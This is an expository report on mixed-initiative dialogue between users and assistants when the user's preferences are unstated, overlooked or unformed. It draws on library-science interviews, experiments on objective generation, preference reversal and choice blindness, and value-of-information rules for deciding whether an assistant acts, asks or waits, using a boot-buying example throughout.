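# Mixed-initiative dialogue for users who are unsure what they want

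## What mixed-initiative dialogue is and why a user's goal may be uncertain

Mixed-initiative dialogue is a conversation between a person and a computer system in which either can take the lead by asking a question, making a suggestion or changing direction. Researchers have used the idea since about 1970 in tutoring programs, planning tools, calendar assistants and search systems. It is especially useful when someone asks for something before knowing exactly what they want.

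Suppose someone who has never been hiking tells an assistant, "Buy me some boots for a week in the mountains next month." A user's goal, in this report, is the outcome they want together with their preferences among ways of reaching it. The outcome is clear enough here, since the hiker wants boots suitable for the trip. Most of the preferences are missing from the message, for different reasons.

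The hiker can spend about $150 and would say so if the assistant asked. The budget is an *unstated preference*, one the user holds but has not mentioned. The hiker will also be carrying a tent and a week's food, and does not want to turn an ankle two days' walk from a road, but does not think about the height of a boot's collar while typing the request. If the assistant showed a low shoe beside a high boot and mentioned the heavy pack, the hiker would see straight away that ankle support matters. Ankle support is an *overlooked preference*, one that does not occur to the user unaided but that the user recognises as important when shown it. The rubber lugs on a hiking sole vary in depth, but the hiker has never heard of them and has no opinion about how deep they should be. This is an *unformed preference*, which the hiker can form only after seeing some options or learning something, for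 instance that deep lugs grip well in mud and feel clumsy on pavement.

The user's message leaves out the budget, the collar height and the tread alike, so the assistant can't tell from it which of the three cases applies to each. Asking directly doesn't reliably settle this either. If the assistant asks how deep the tread should be, many people without a preference will answer "medium", which looks just like a preference they already had, such as a budget. Which case applies also depends on the person and the moment, not on the feature itself. Someone who has walked in the hills for twenty years may have firm views about tread and just not have mentioned them.

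### Sharing the lead

Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, adopt a definition from Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, who uses "mixed-initiative" for methods that support "an efficient, natural interleaving of contributions by users and automated services", with the aim of converging on a solution to a problem. They contrast this with two familiar annoyances, the colleague who does nothing without instructions and the telephone menu that dictates every step. An assistant like the colleague would buy the hiker whatever pair came top of the search results. An assistant like the telephone menu would make the hiker fill in fifteen fields, including lug depth, with no way to ask "what do people usually wear with a heavy pack?"

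Their own design shows what sharing the lead involves, using a purchase as its running example. A user says that she wants to buy an LCD projector for her class. The system can interpret this in three ways. She may be reporting a wish, mentioning something she is doing on her own (a fair reply would be "good luck with that"), or proposing that she and the system make the purchase together. The system favours the third interpretation where it can, because its role is to assist. Even then, it does not start buying immediately, because one component interprets the words and a separate one, the Task Manager, decides whether to commit to the goal. This separation lets the system check the request first. If the user asked for a projector at nine in the morning and asks again at five, the system can find out whether she wants a second projector or has forgotten about the first.

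Once the system has committed itself, it needs to agree on a budget with the user, and it considers the following cases in order. If they have already agreed on a figure, it is done. If it has committed to a figure itself, it reports that figure, and if it only favours one, it proposes it. If it believes the user has a figure in mind, it checks with her. If neither seems to have a preference, it asks her for a figure. She says "fifteen hundred dollars", and the system treats her answer as a proposal, which under Ferguson and Allen's definitions means that she desires that budget and will commit to it if the system does.

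This works well for a budget. For tread depth, the last step goes wrong because the system asks the hiker precisely when the hiker has no preference to report, then records any answer as a desire. Ferguson and Allen note in parentheses that other strategies are possible at this point, and those strategies become necessary when the preference is unformed.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the term is in the title of Jaime Carbonell's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*, from around 1970. Carbonell's program, SCHOLAR, taught geography by typed conversation. In a sample session printed in Carbonell and Collins (1974), the student ignores a question from the program and asks to hear something about Peru. SCHOLAR gives some facts, then reminds the student to answer the earlier question or ask a new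 one. Later it accepts the student's figure for the area of Argentina as roughly right, supplies a better one, and corrects a mistake about Peru's neighbours. SCHOLAR generated its questions, answers and corrections from a stored network of facts, in no scripted order, and the student could interrupt at any time.

Both sides could lead, but in a geography lesson there is little doubt about what counts as a right answer. For example, Chile lies south of Peru regardless of what the student thinks. The question of what a person wants had come up slightly earlier, in library science.

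Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, set out to describe what happens when someone comes to a reference desk. Taylor, a library director, distinguished four levels of need:

- The *visceral* need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words.
- The *conscious* need is a rambling mental description of an area of indecision.
- The *formalized* need is a clear statement of the question.
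- The *compromised* need is the question as the person actually presents it, recast to suit what the library's files seem able to deliver.

People who do not know the librarian well tend to start with the compromised version of their need, often by asking for a particular book or journal. A skilled librarian works back from that request to the formalized need, and perhaps to the conscious one, before planning a search. Online shoppers also tend to start with a compromised version. A search for "waterproof hiking boots, size 9" may reflect the filters on a shop's website more than the hiker's own thoughts about walking in the mountains.

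Taylor's librarians collected several kinds of information in these interviews, including the subject, the person's motive and background, and the sort of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought the motive was probably the most important, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. For example, one request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to be about a broad company proposal on commercial aviation.

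Two of the cases Taylor reports illustrate different jobs for a librarian. In the first, an engineer asks for material on "contact terminals". The librarian suggests spring terminals, then soldered ones, and learns after a few exchanges that the engineer means the wrapped type. The engineer already knew this, so the librarian only had to find it out. The second case is a remark from another interview: "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." Here the user has not yet decided when the conversation starts. Taylor's general account allows for this, because the underlying need changes as information arrives, and a question is more like a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, than a command.

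The evidence behind this account is modest. Taylor interviewed specialist librarians in open-ended sessions of sixty to ninety minutes, and said that no quantitative data on the process existed. Librarians may also overrate how often people need their help. A supplementary exercise, in which about twenty undergraduates wrote up their own searches, does give the searchers' view. One student had to change the question when the available sources gave too little to answer it. The four levels are best read as an informed description by practitioners.

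Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, used the same observation to criticise the search engines of their time. Those systems looked for the document that most closely matched the user's request. Belkin and colleagues pointed out that this assumes users can specify what they need. It also treats a request as a small sample of the ideal document, although a document sets out what its author knows and a request mostly reflects what its writer does not know. They called the user's condition an *anomalous state of knowledge*, in which the person recognises that something is missing from their understanding of a problem but cannot say precisely what would fill the gap. On this view, it makes little sense to demand an exact request from someone who is asking because they lack knowledge.

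Their alternative was to have the user describe the problem in two or three paragraphs instead of stating a request. The system would build a representation of the problem from that text, choose a suitable search strategy, and show the user an abstract with an explanation of why it had picked that abstract. A short dialogue would then establish whether the strategy was sensible, whether the document helped, and whether the user's need had changed, and the cycle would repeat.

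In a design study with thirty-five people, Belkin and colleagues judged that ordinary matching was intuitively suitable for only two of them. This judgment rests on the researchers' own reading of the problem statements. They did not test the search strategies or the dialogue, so the study supports their account of the problem much more than their proposed solution.

In the 1990s, James Allen, George Ferguson and colleagues at the University of Rochester built the planning and scheduling assistants TRAINS-95 and then TRIPS, in which a person and a program worked out transport plans together. Other researchers were debating whether software agents should do tasks for people or whether better graphical controls should leave people in charge. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), presented mixed initiative as a way to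 resolve that debate. In this approach, the person and the computer each contribute what they do best, when it is most useful.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut examined each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to consult the calendar or make an appointment. It then waited, asked the user, or acted, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. When it could not identify a day from the message, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a system that does less but gets it right over one that makes a bold guess the user must undo.

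LookOut explicitly handles uncertainty about the user's goal, but only the program is uncertain. A person reading an email about lunch on Thursday generally knows whether it belongs in the calendar. The library tradition had allowed for users who do not know what they want, and both assumptions about users persist in later work. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) takes up a proposal by Radlinski and Craswell that a conversational system should let users "reveal and/or discover" what they need, but it limits its scope to needs that existed before the conversation began, which leaves little room for discovery.

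### Drawing out a preference and forming one

The established term for revealing is *preference elicitation*, which means drawing out preferences that the user is assumed to hold already. The term for discovering is *preference construction*, in which the user forms a preference while someone is asking, showing or explaining.

The hiker already has a budget of $150, so if the assistant records $300, the hiker can point out the error. The hiker has no earlier preference about tread depth to check the assistant's record against. If the assistant begins its explanation with muddy descents, the hiker may want deep lugs, but if it begins with long stretches of road, the same hiker may want shallow ones. Either answer would be reported accurately, but the assistant would have influenced it, which is uncomfortable for a tool meant to carry out the user's wishes. Ankle support falls between these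 cases. Experiments suggest that people quite often overlook their own objectives, and here the hiker already cares about not getting hurt, so the dialogue only has to connect that concern to a feature of the boot.

Tread depth is often a technical question rather than a matter of preference. The hiker wants to stay upright, and somebody who knows the route can tell which sole will achieve that. In those cases, Belkin and colleagues' approach carries over well, which means asking about the trip rather than the lugs. But if the route is half mud and half hard track, a sole that grips better on one part will be less comfortable on the other. Technical knowledge can narrow the choice, but only the hiker can decide how much discomfort to accept, and the hiker has not yet thought about it.

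Uncertainty about a user's goal matters more once an assistant can spend money, send messages or change files, because mistakes become harder to undo. A user can quickly skip a poor search result. When LookOut guessed wrong, the user still saw roughly the right part of the calendar and could correct or discard the draft appointment. But a user has to return unwanted boots before the return period ends, can't make someone forget an email they have read, and may be unable to recover an overwritten file.

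A second, less obvious drawback is that users miss what they would have learned from browsing search results. Someone scrolling past forty pairs of boots will notice that some are tall and some have chunky soles, and may start to wonder why. An assistant that goes directly from request to purchase takes away the hiker's best chance to form a preference before buying, so the hiker doesn't learn about tread until the first wet descent.

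An assistant should not question people about everything. Horvitz counted the bother of a needless question as a disadvantage, and a hiker whose route is dry and level does not need to choose lugs carefully. The assistant can ask what the hiker wants to spend, but it can also show a low shoe next to a high boot or explain what lugs are for. It can act, or take only part of an action, such as putting a pair in the basket without paying. It can also wait, because a hiker who has not chosen a route will be able to say much more about boots after choosing one.

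## What people can and cannot report about their own goals

An assistant could start with a broad question, such as "What matters to you in a pair of boots?" Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students similar questions about familiar decisions. The students left out roughly half of what they later said mattered to them.

### How much people leave out

Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision, such as where to study for an MBA. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives and ticked the ones that applied to them. Next, they marked each ticked item that matched something they had already written. These items counted as "self-generated", and the other ticked items counted as "recognised". Finally, participants ranked or rated all the ticked items by importance.

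Study 1 had 62 usable participants, all full-time MBA students, who imagined choosing a business school again. On average, they produced 6.0 relevant objectives themselves and recognised 7.6 more. Although they had all made this choice in real life not long before, 71% missed at least one of the five objectives they went on to rank highest, and 10% missed the top one. Laziness does not explain the result well, because the students with the shortest lists did not recognise the most new items.

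The students in Study 1 ranked the items straight after comparing their lists, so they knew which ones they had thought of themselves. In Study 2, Bond and colleagues waited a week before asking 70 executive-MBA students for the ranking. These students had produced an average of 6.6 objectives and recognised 7.7, and 35% had not produced the one they ranked first. The 28 students in Study 3 faced a real decision because they were looking for summer internships. They had a week to think about their objectives, a reminder partway through and encouragement to talk to other people, but they still produced only 6.8 and recognised another 7.9.

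People may tick too many items on a long list because it is easy to agree that, for example, an internship should let you "meet interesting people". Study 3 offers a partial check, because about five days later the students rated each objective they had ticked on a scale from 1 to 9. Bond and colleagues added a decoy, the chance to mentor other employees, which no student had mentioned. They also added a baseline item from the master list, better communication skills, which only five students had ticked.

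| Objective | Average importance (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Self-generated | 7.4 |
| Recognised | 6.8 |
| Baseline item | 4.7 |
| Decoy | 2.9 |

The students clearly did not rate everything highly. But the decoy appeared only in the rating email, not on the list they ticked, so nobody knows how many would have ticked it. Careless ticking may well have inflated the count of recognised objectives, but it is less likely to explain why a third of the executive students ranked a missed objective first. Students also matched their lists generously, which caused an error in the other direction by making their original lists look more complete than they were. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts.

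Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software in the 1990s, when he interviewed twelve executives, each for about an hour, on what the new company should achieve. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. The executives agreed that the full list represented the company's goals, though agreeing to a group's list is a weaker test than ticking items for oneself.

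None of this shows that people who overlook objectives make worse decisions. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on that.

### Which prompts help

People omit more objectives of some kinds than of others. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers sorted the earlier answers into four categories per decision. In the first study, students had listed an average of 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst, compared with 1.8 and 1.4 if their answers had been evenly spread. A hiker might similarly mention three things about comfort and nothing about injury. Students also stopped too soon, since even in their best category they listed fewer objectives than they later ticked.

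Category names can prompt people to list more objectives without reducing the number they miss. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". However, they were also attempting the task a second time, which may account for much of the increase. In the next experiment, with 158 MBA students, some had headings from the start. They listed more objectives than students without headings (12.7 against 9.2), but later recognised just as many that they had missed. They seem to have described the same concerns in finer detail.

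If anything, seeing sample objectives made students miss more of their own. Students who saw four examples, three of them about reputation or ranking, later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The examples probably kept students focused on similar objectives.

The last experiment compared six follow-up prompts. First, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average. Most then read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on their first attempt, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

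| Follow-up prompt | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

The question in the first row resembles the "anything else?" that shop assistants and web forms end with, and four in five students had nothing to add. The warning accounted for most of the improvement. Adding category names to the warning did not reliably help, but higher targets led students to list more objectives. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.2 versus 7.3), although the warning had just told them to expect this.

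An assistant can use such a prompt without knowing anything about boots. It can tell the hiker that most people forget roughly half of what matters to them, then ask for three more things. This may well remind the hiker of ankle support, but a hiker who has never heard of lugs still won't have a view on how deep they should be.

### Whether there is a preference to report

Bond and colleagues treat a ticked objective as something the student cared about all along, but many psychologists would be more careful. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments, including some of his own, and concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Simon and colleagues (2008), crediting John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade, among others, say that forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology.

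The idea is testable. If a preference already exists, two equivalent ways of asking about it should give the same answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets in which each chip was worth 25 cents. One pair looked like this:

- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

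Players considered a safe bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. They first chose which bet they would rather play, and split about evenly. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About 88% priced the long shot higher, as did 87% of the players who had chosen the safe bet over it.

A player who prices one bet higher but prefers to play another can lose money without gambling if they stick to those answers. Suppose they price a long shot at 14 chips and a safe bet at 8, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 14 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. The player has then lost 6 chips and holds no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in this pattern.

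Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, so people start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When choosing, they pay more attention to the odds. If so, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic and his co-workers found that the rate fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. By the same logic, a hiker might name a higher price for the waterproof boots and still pick the lighter pair when shown both.

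In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals and considered thirteen possible flaws in it. They gave participants incentives to take the task seriously and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but the reversals remained.

One can still hold that people have stable preferences and that poor questions measure them badly. Slovic quotes a comparison by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler with baseball umpires. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which illustrates the matching view that people's values already exist and people report them with some error. Another says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them, which illustrates the constructive view. On the matching view, asking for a selling price is a poor way to measure a value that already exists. Two sets of experiments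 from the 1990s give this view some support, because preference reversals disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost heavily when they were inconsistent.

Practice may have helped those traders discover what they had wanted all along. But the penalties may also have taught them to pick a rule and stick to it, and their answers would look the same either way. If the hiker has a stable preference, an assistant will find it by asking a better question, but if not, whatever question it asks will help shape the answer. The casino bets were also unfamiliar things to price, so they are no reason to think that the hiker makes up a $150 budget on the spot.

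### Explaining a choice

People who can't list what they want may still be able to say why they chose something. Taylor's librarians relied on asking why a person needed information, which is a fact about the person's work. Asking why someone liked one boot better than another is different, because it asks for the cause of a judgement. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to such causes. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarise the argument in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people answer from general theories about what should have mattered, and they are right when the theory happens to be right.

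Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme had carried on the work of *Telling More Than We Can Know*, perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research. They offered their own work on *choice blindness* to fill the gap. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

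People immediately noticed that the face they had chosen had been switched for another in 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Counting what they said afterwards too, they noticed at most 26% of the switches. The reasons they gave for choosing the substituted face were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for faces they had actually chosen. Some mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Others must have been thinking of the original, such as a participant who praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the substituted photograph.

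The same team has since reported the effect with tastes, smells and political attitudes, and other groups have reported it with sounds and textures. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments at the University of Tübingen that tested whether people fail to notice the switch or notice it and keep quiet. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped their choice in eight trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not objected to. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

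The evidence is weaker for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original test. With those faces, 23 participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Two other results also suggest that politeness doesn't fully explain why people stay silent. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, found that a warning helped people detect swaps sooner but not more often. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2013), people who had received the wrong face became more likely to choose it later. Some people probably miss the swap, while others notice it and go along with it.

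A hiker who says "fine, thanks" to the wrong boots may not have noticed the mistake, or may assume the assistant had a reason for choosing them. Both possibilities are awkward for an assistant, and in either case the hiker might go on to explain why the boots are a good choice.

People describe their choices more accurately when they can name the attributes they are comparing. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*) asked people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then report how they had decided. The researchers checked these reports against models of the actual choices. Accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Choosing boots is more like choosing a home than choosing a face, since a hiker can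 at least compare weight, height and price.

### Describing a preference or demonstrating it

A user could also let an assistant learn from their choices instead of describing what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches. Its 267 subjects each chose between two lotteries 13 times, then, with those choices still visible, wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices, and another received the prompt. Each then predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new, similar pairs.

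The agent given the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent given the prompt 71%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a decision out of thirteen per person. An agent given no information about the person was right 65% of the time, so the prompt added about six percentage points and the choices about nine. Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the prompt, but two from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

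Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects were poor judges of which worked better for them. Each had to choose one of the two agents to make decisions for them, and where the agents differed in accuracy, 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing a good prompt. They had Claude describe each subject's preferences from the same 13 choices, and an agent given that description reached 73%, so most of the information can be put into words. Effort may matter as well as skill, since Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' prompts averaged 239. The main results held when they replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than the subjects' prompts.

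These subjects had just made thirteen relevant choices and could look back at them while writing. Someone typing a request for boots usually hasn't made any such choices, so ordinary prompts may well be less informative than the ones in this experiment.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied a similar gap in people's opinions of AI responses. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated responses from 21 language models.

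Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to responses that had it. The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first used features of the text, such as counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, and found no detectable link on average. When they used other participants' opinions of each model instead, people who put factuality relatively high tended to favour models that others found factual, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. The effect was slight. Moving up one standard deviation in both a person's priority for a quality and a model's reputation for it added about 0.9 points on a hundred-point scale, while ratings within a typical conversation ranged over 52 points.

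The count of numbers and capitals was barely related to how factual people found a response, so much of the first result may be due to a poor measure rather than to people not knowing their own priorities.

Response length had the strongest link to ratings, although the survey had not mentioned it. Longer responses generally got higher ratings, but participants who asked for shorter ones in written comments gave length less weight, even when those comments came from earlier conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length. Comments on a response they had just read were more useful here than general statements of values.

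Stated priorities and comments from a person's other conversations did little to improve prediction. A model with no personal information put pairs of unseen responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and adding the comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better general model.

### Which preferences are unstated, overlooked or unformed

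The objectives that students wrote down unaided were only *unstated*. Bond and colleagues got them by asking, as an assistant would ask for the hiker's budget. Some PRISM participants' views about length may also have been unstated, since the survey never asked about length, but participants may instead have formed those views by reading several long answers.

Objectives that people recognise on a list are the best evidence for *overlooked* preferences, but reading the list may also create a preference. A student may start to want a prestigious internship only after seeing prestige listed. High ratings five days later show that the wish lasted, but they do not show that the student had it before reading the list. The students choosing a business school are more likely to have overlooked something, because they had already been through the decision. A first-time hiker who ticks "deep lugs"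 may well be forming the preference while ticking.

The casino bets are the most plausible examples of unformed preferences, and an assistant could run a similar check. It could ask the hiker to choose between two boots with different tread, then ask how much extra they would pay for the deeper lugs. If the preference is firm, the two answers should agree. The check is imperfect because people may misread one of the questions, or remember their first answer and repeat it.

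Ellis and Huang's subjects don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Their choices were regular enough for an agent to predict many of them, and Claude could describe the pattern better than they could. If they would have recognised Claude's description as their own, they had something close to an overlooked preference. The experiment didn't check this, but an assistant could tell the hiker, "You seem to pick the lighter boot unless the route is wet," and ask whether that is right. People readily accepted the wrong photograph, so a "yes" would be weaker evidence than a correction.

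## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant has to decide how to handle a request even when it can't tell what is missing from it. Horvitz gave LookOut a rule for this decision that compares the expected values of acting, asking and doing nothing.

### Two thresholds

The rule uses a possible goal, the probability that the user has that goal, and a utility for each outcome, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. Suppose the assistant has found a pair of high boots for $140, and the hiker's possible goal is to buy them. The utilities in this example are illustrative.

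| | Hiker wants the boots | Hiker does not want them |
|---|---|---|
| Order them | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing is fairly good if the hiker doesn't want the boots, but poor if the hiker does, because the hiker then has to find and buy them alone. Asking avoids the mistakes of acting when the hiker doesn't want them and doing nothing when the hiker does, but it takes some of the hiker's time.

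If p is the probability that the hiker wants the boots, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by p and 1 − p:

- Order: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.85 × p + 0.65 × (1 − p) = 0.65 + 0.2p
- Do nothing: 0.3 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

Each of these is a straight line, and the best choice changes where two lines cross. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.8 − 0.5p = 0.65 + 0.2p, which gives p ≈ 0.21. Asking and ordering are equally good when 0.65 + 0.2p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.81. So the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.21, ask when it is between 0.21 and 0.81, and order the boots when it is above 0.81. If the assistant couldn't ask, it should order the boots when p is above about 0.53 and do nothing when it is below.

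The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that the program should be surer before it acts when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is worse then, and can be less sure when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help is worse. A bigger screen also lowers the threshold, because a calendar opened by mistake covers less of what the user was looking at.

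Now suppose that deep lugs set these boots apart, and the assistant asks whether the hiker wants deep lugs. A hiker who has never heard of lugs can barely answer, so asking is worth less, say 0.5 if the boots are right for the hiker and 0.6 if they are wrong. Its expected utility becomes 0.6 − 0.1p, and the thresholds move to 0.50 and about 0.55. This removes almost all of the range in which asking was best. Even at its best point, asking improves on the alternatives by about 0.01, compared with 0.22 before.

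LookOut got its probabilities from a text classifier that its developers first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. The system came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also studied when to make an offer. Records from several users showed that people spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar, though the delay levelled off for the longest ones. LookOut therefore timed its offer according to the length of the email. If the user didn't reply, it waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then apologised and disappeared. If the user said "hmmm", it waited a little longer. Horvitz doesn't report a test of whether any of this saved people time.

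### What an answer is worth

LookOut dealt with one goal and one question at a time, whereas a boot-buying assistant may have forty pairs to choose from and a dozen things it could ask. Decision theorists had worked out the general rule by the 1960s. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the final decision from learning an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. For a question q with possible answers y:

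VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

V(now) is the expected utility of the best action given the assistant's current beliefs. V(after y) is that utility after the assistant receives answer y and updates its beliefs, and the sum averages V(after y) over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. A question is worth asking when its value of information is greater than the utility lost by asking it.

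The table of utilities above is a special case in which the hiker always answers correctly. The assistant then orders the boots if the hiker wants them, for a utility of 1, and doesn't order them otherwise, for 0.8. The interruption lowers the utility by 0.15 either way, which gives the 0.85 and 0.65 in the table. At p = 0.5, the assistant's best option without asking is to do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.55. A correct answer raises that to 0.9, so the value of information is 0.35, well above the 0.15 lost by interrupting. At p = 0.9, the value of information is only 0.08, so the assistant should order without asking.

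The lower figures for asking, 0.5 and 0.6, are consistent with the same penalty for asking and a less reliable hiker, who says yes only half the time when the boots are right and one time in sixteen when they are wrong. If the hiker's replies did not depend on which boots were right, the value of information would be zero and asking would never be best.

A question also has zero value when no answer would change what the assistant does. If every boot in the hiker's size has the same lugs, there is no point asking about lugs, however unsure the assistant is about which ones the hiker prefers. This is the main difference from expected information gain, which measures only how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. A question that prevents a $300 mistake can be worth asking when a question about laces, with an equally uncertain answer, is not.

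### Estimating the value with a language model

The formula needs probabilities for what the user wants and for what the user will say, and a typed request supplies neither. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get both from a language model, in four steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate for what the user wants.
2. For each question it might ask, it predicts how a user with each of those wants would reply. The questions are yes/no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of replies small.
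3. It reads each imagined reply as if the user had sent it, and gives new probabilities.
4. The program compares the best action before and after, subtracts the cost of asking, and puts the best question to the user if any value remains. Otherwise it acts.

After the user gives a real answer, the cycle starts again. The method needs no training and no preset confidence level at which the assistant stops asking.

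The researchers tried it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, the model guessed an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or a patient's illness from a list of 15, for 10 points. In another, it had seen a traveller choose flights five times and had to predict the next choice. The last was a shopping task with details such as size and colour removed. The researchers compared it with methods that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide whether to ask, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

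By the researchers' count, the calculation matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the rivals separately for each condition. With Gemini on the guessing games, it did worse as the penalty for each question rose. At a penalty of 0.05 points, it scored 5.01 and the best rival 3.65. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 for asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, it should score at least 0 on average. Gemini's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high, and its probabilities were noticeably less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

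Dong and colleagues supplied the questions in advance, so the results show how well the method chooses among questions but not how well a model writes them. They also applied the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first.

### Acting when the user can correct the result

People often find it easier to object to something than to answer a question about it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that takes this into account when deciding whether to act or ask. Acting can give REVOIR information, because the user may respond with a correction. It therefore calculates the value of acting as the immediate expected benefit, plus the expected benefit of a second attempt after a correction, minus the trouble of making the correction.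 REVOIR asks only if asking is worth more.

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the hiker wants high boots. The right pair is worth 1 and the wrong pair 0, and asking would settle the matter but subtract 0.15. If the shop accepts no returns, buying is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.85, so the assistant should ask. If it can put the boots in the basket and let the hiker object, and an objection subtracts 0.1, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 on average, so the assistant should add the boots without asking.

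That calculation assumes the hiker notices the mistake. In the choice-blindness experiments, people failed to notice many of the swapped photographs. If the hiker objects to only half of the wrong boots, acting is worth 0.78 and asking is again the better choice. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction from its own uncertainty, so when it is unsure of the user's intent, it predicts that the user will correct its mistakes. This is reasonable for a user with a clear intent, but optimistic for one who would overlook the collar height.

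REVOIR has a language model write several guesses about the user's intent, score each against the conversation and propose several questions. It then simulates one reply to each question for each guess. Users can set how many words they are willing to read and write, and REVOIR penalizes messages that go over the limit.

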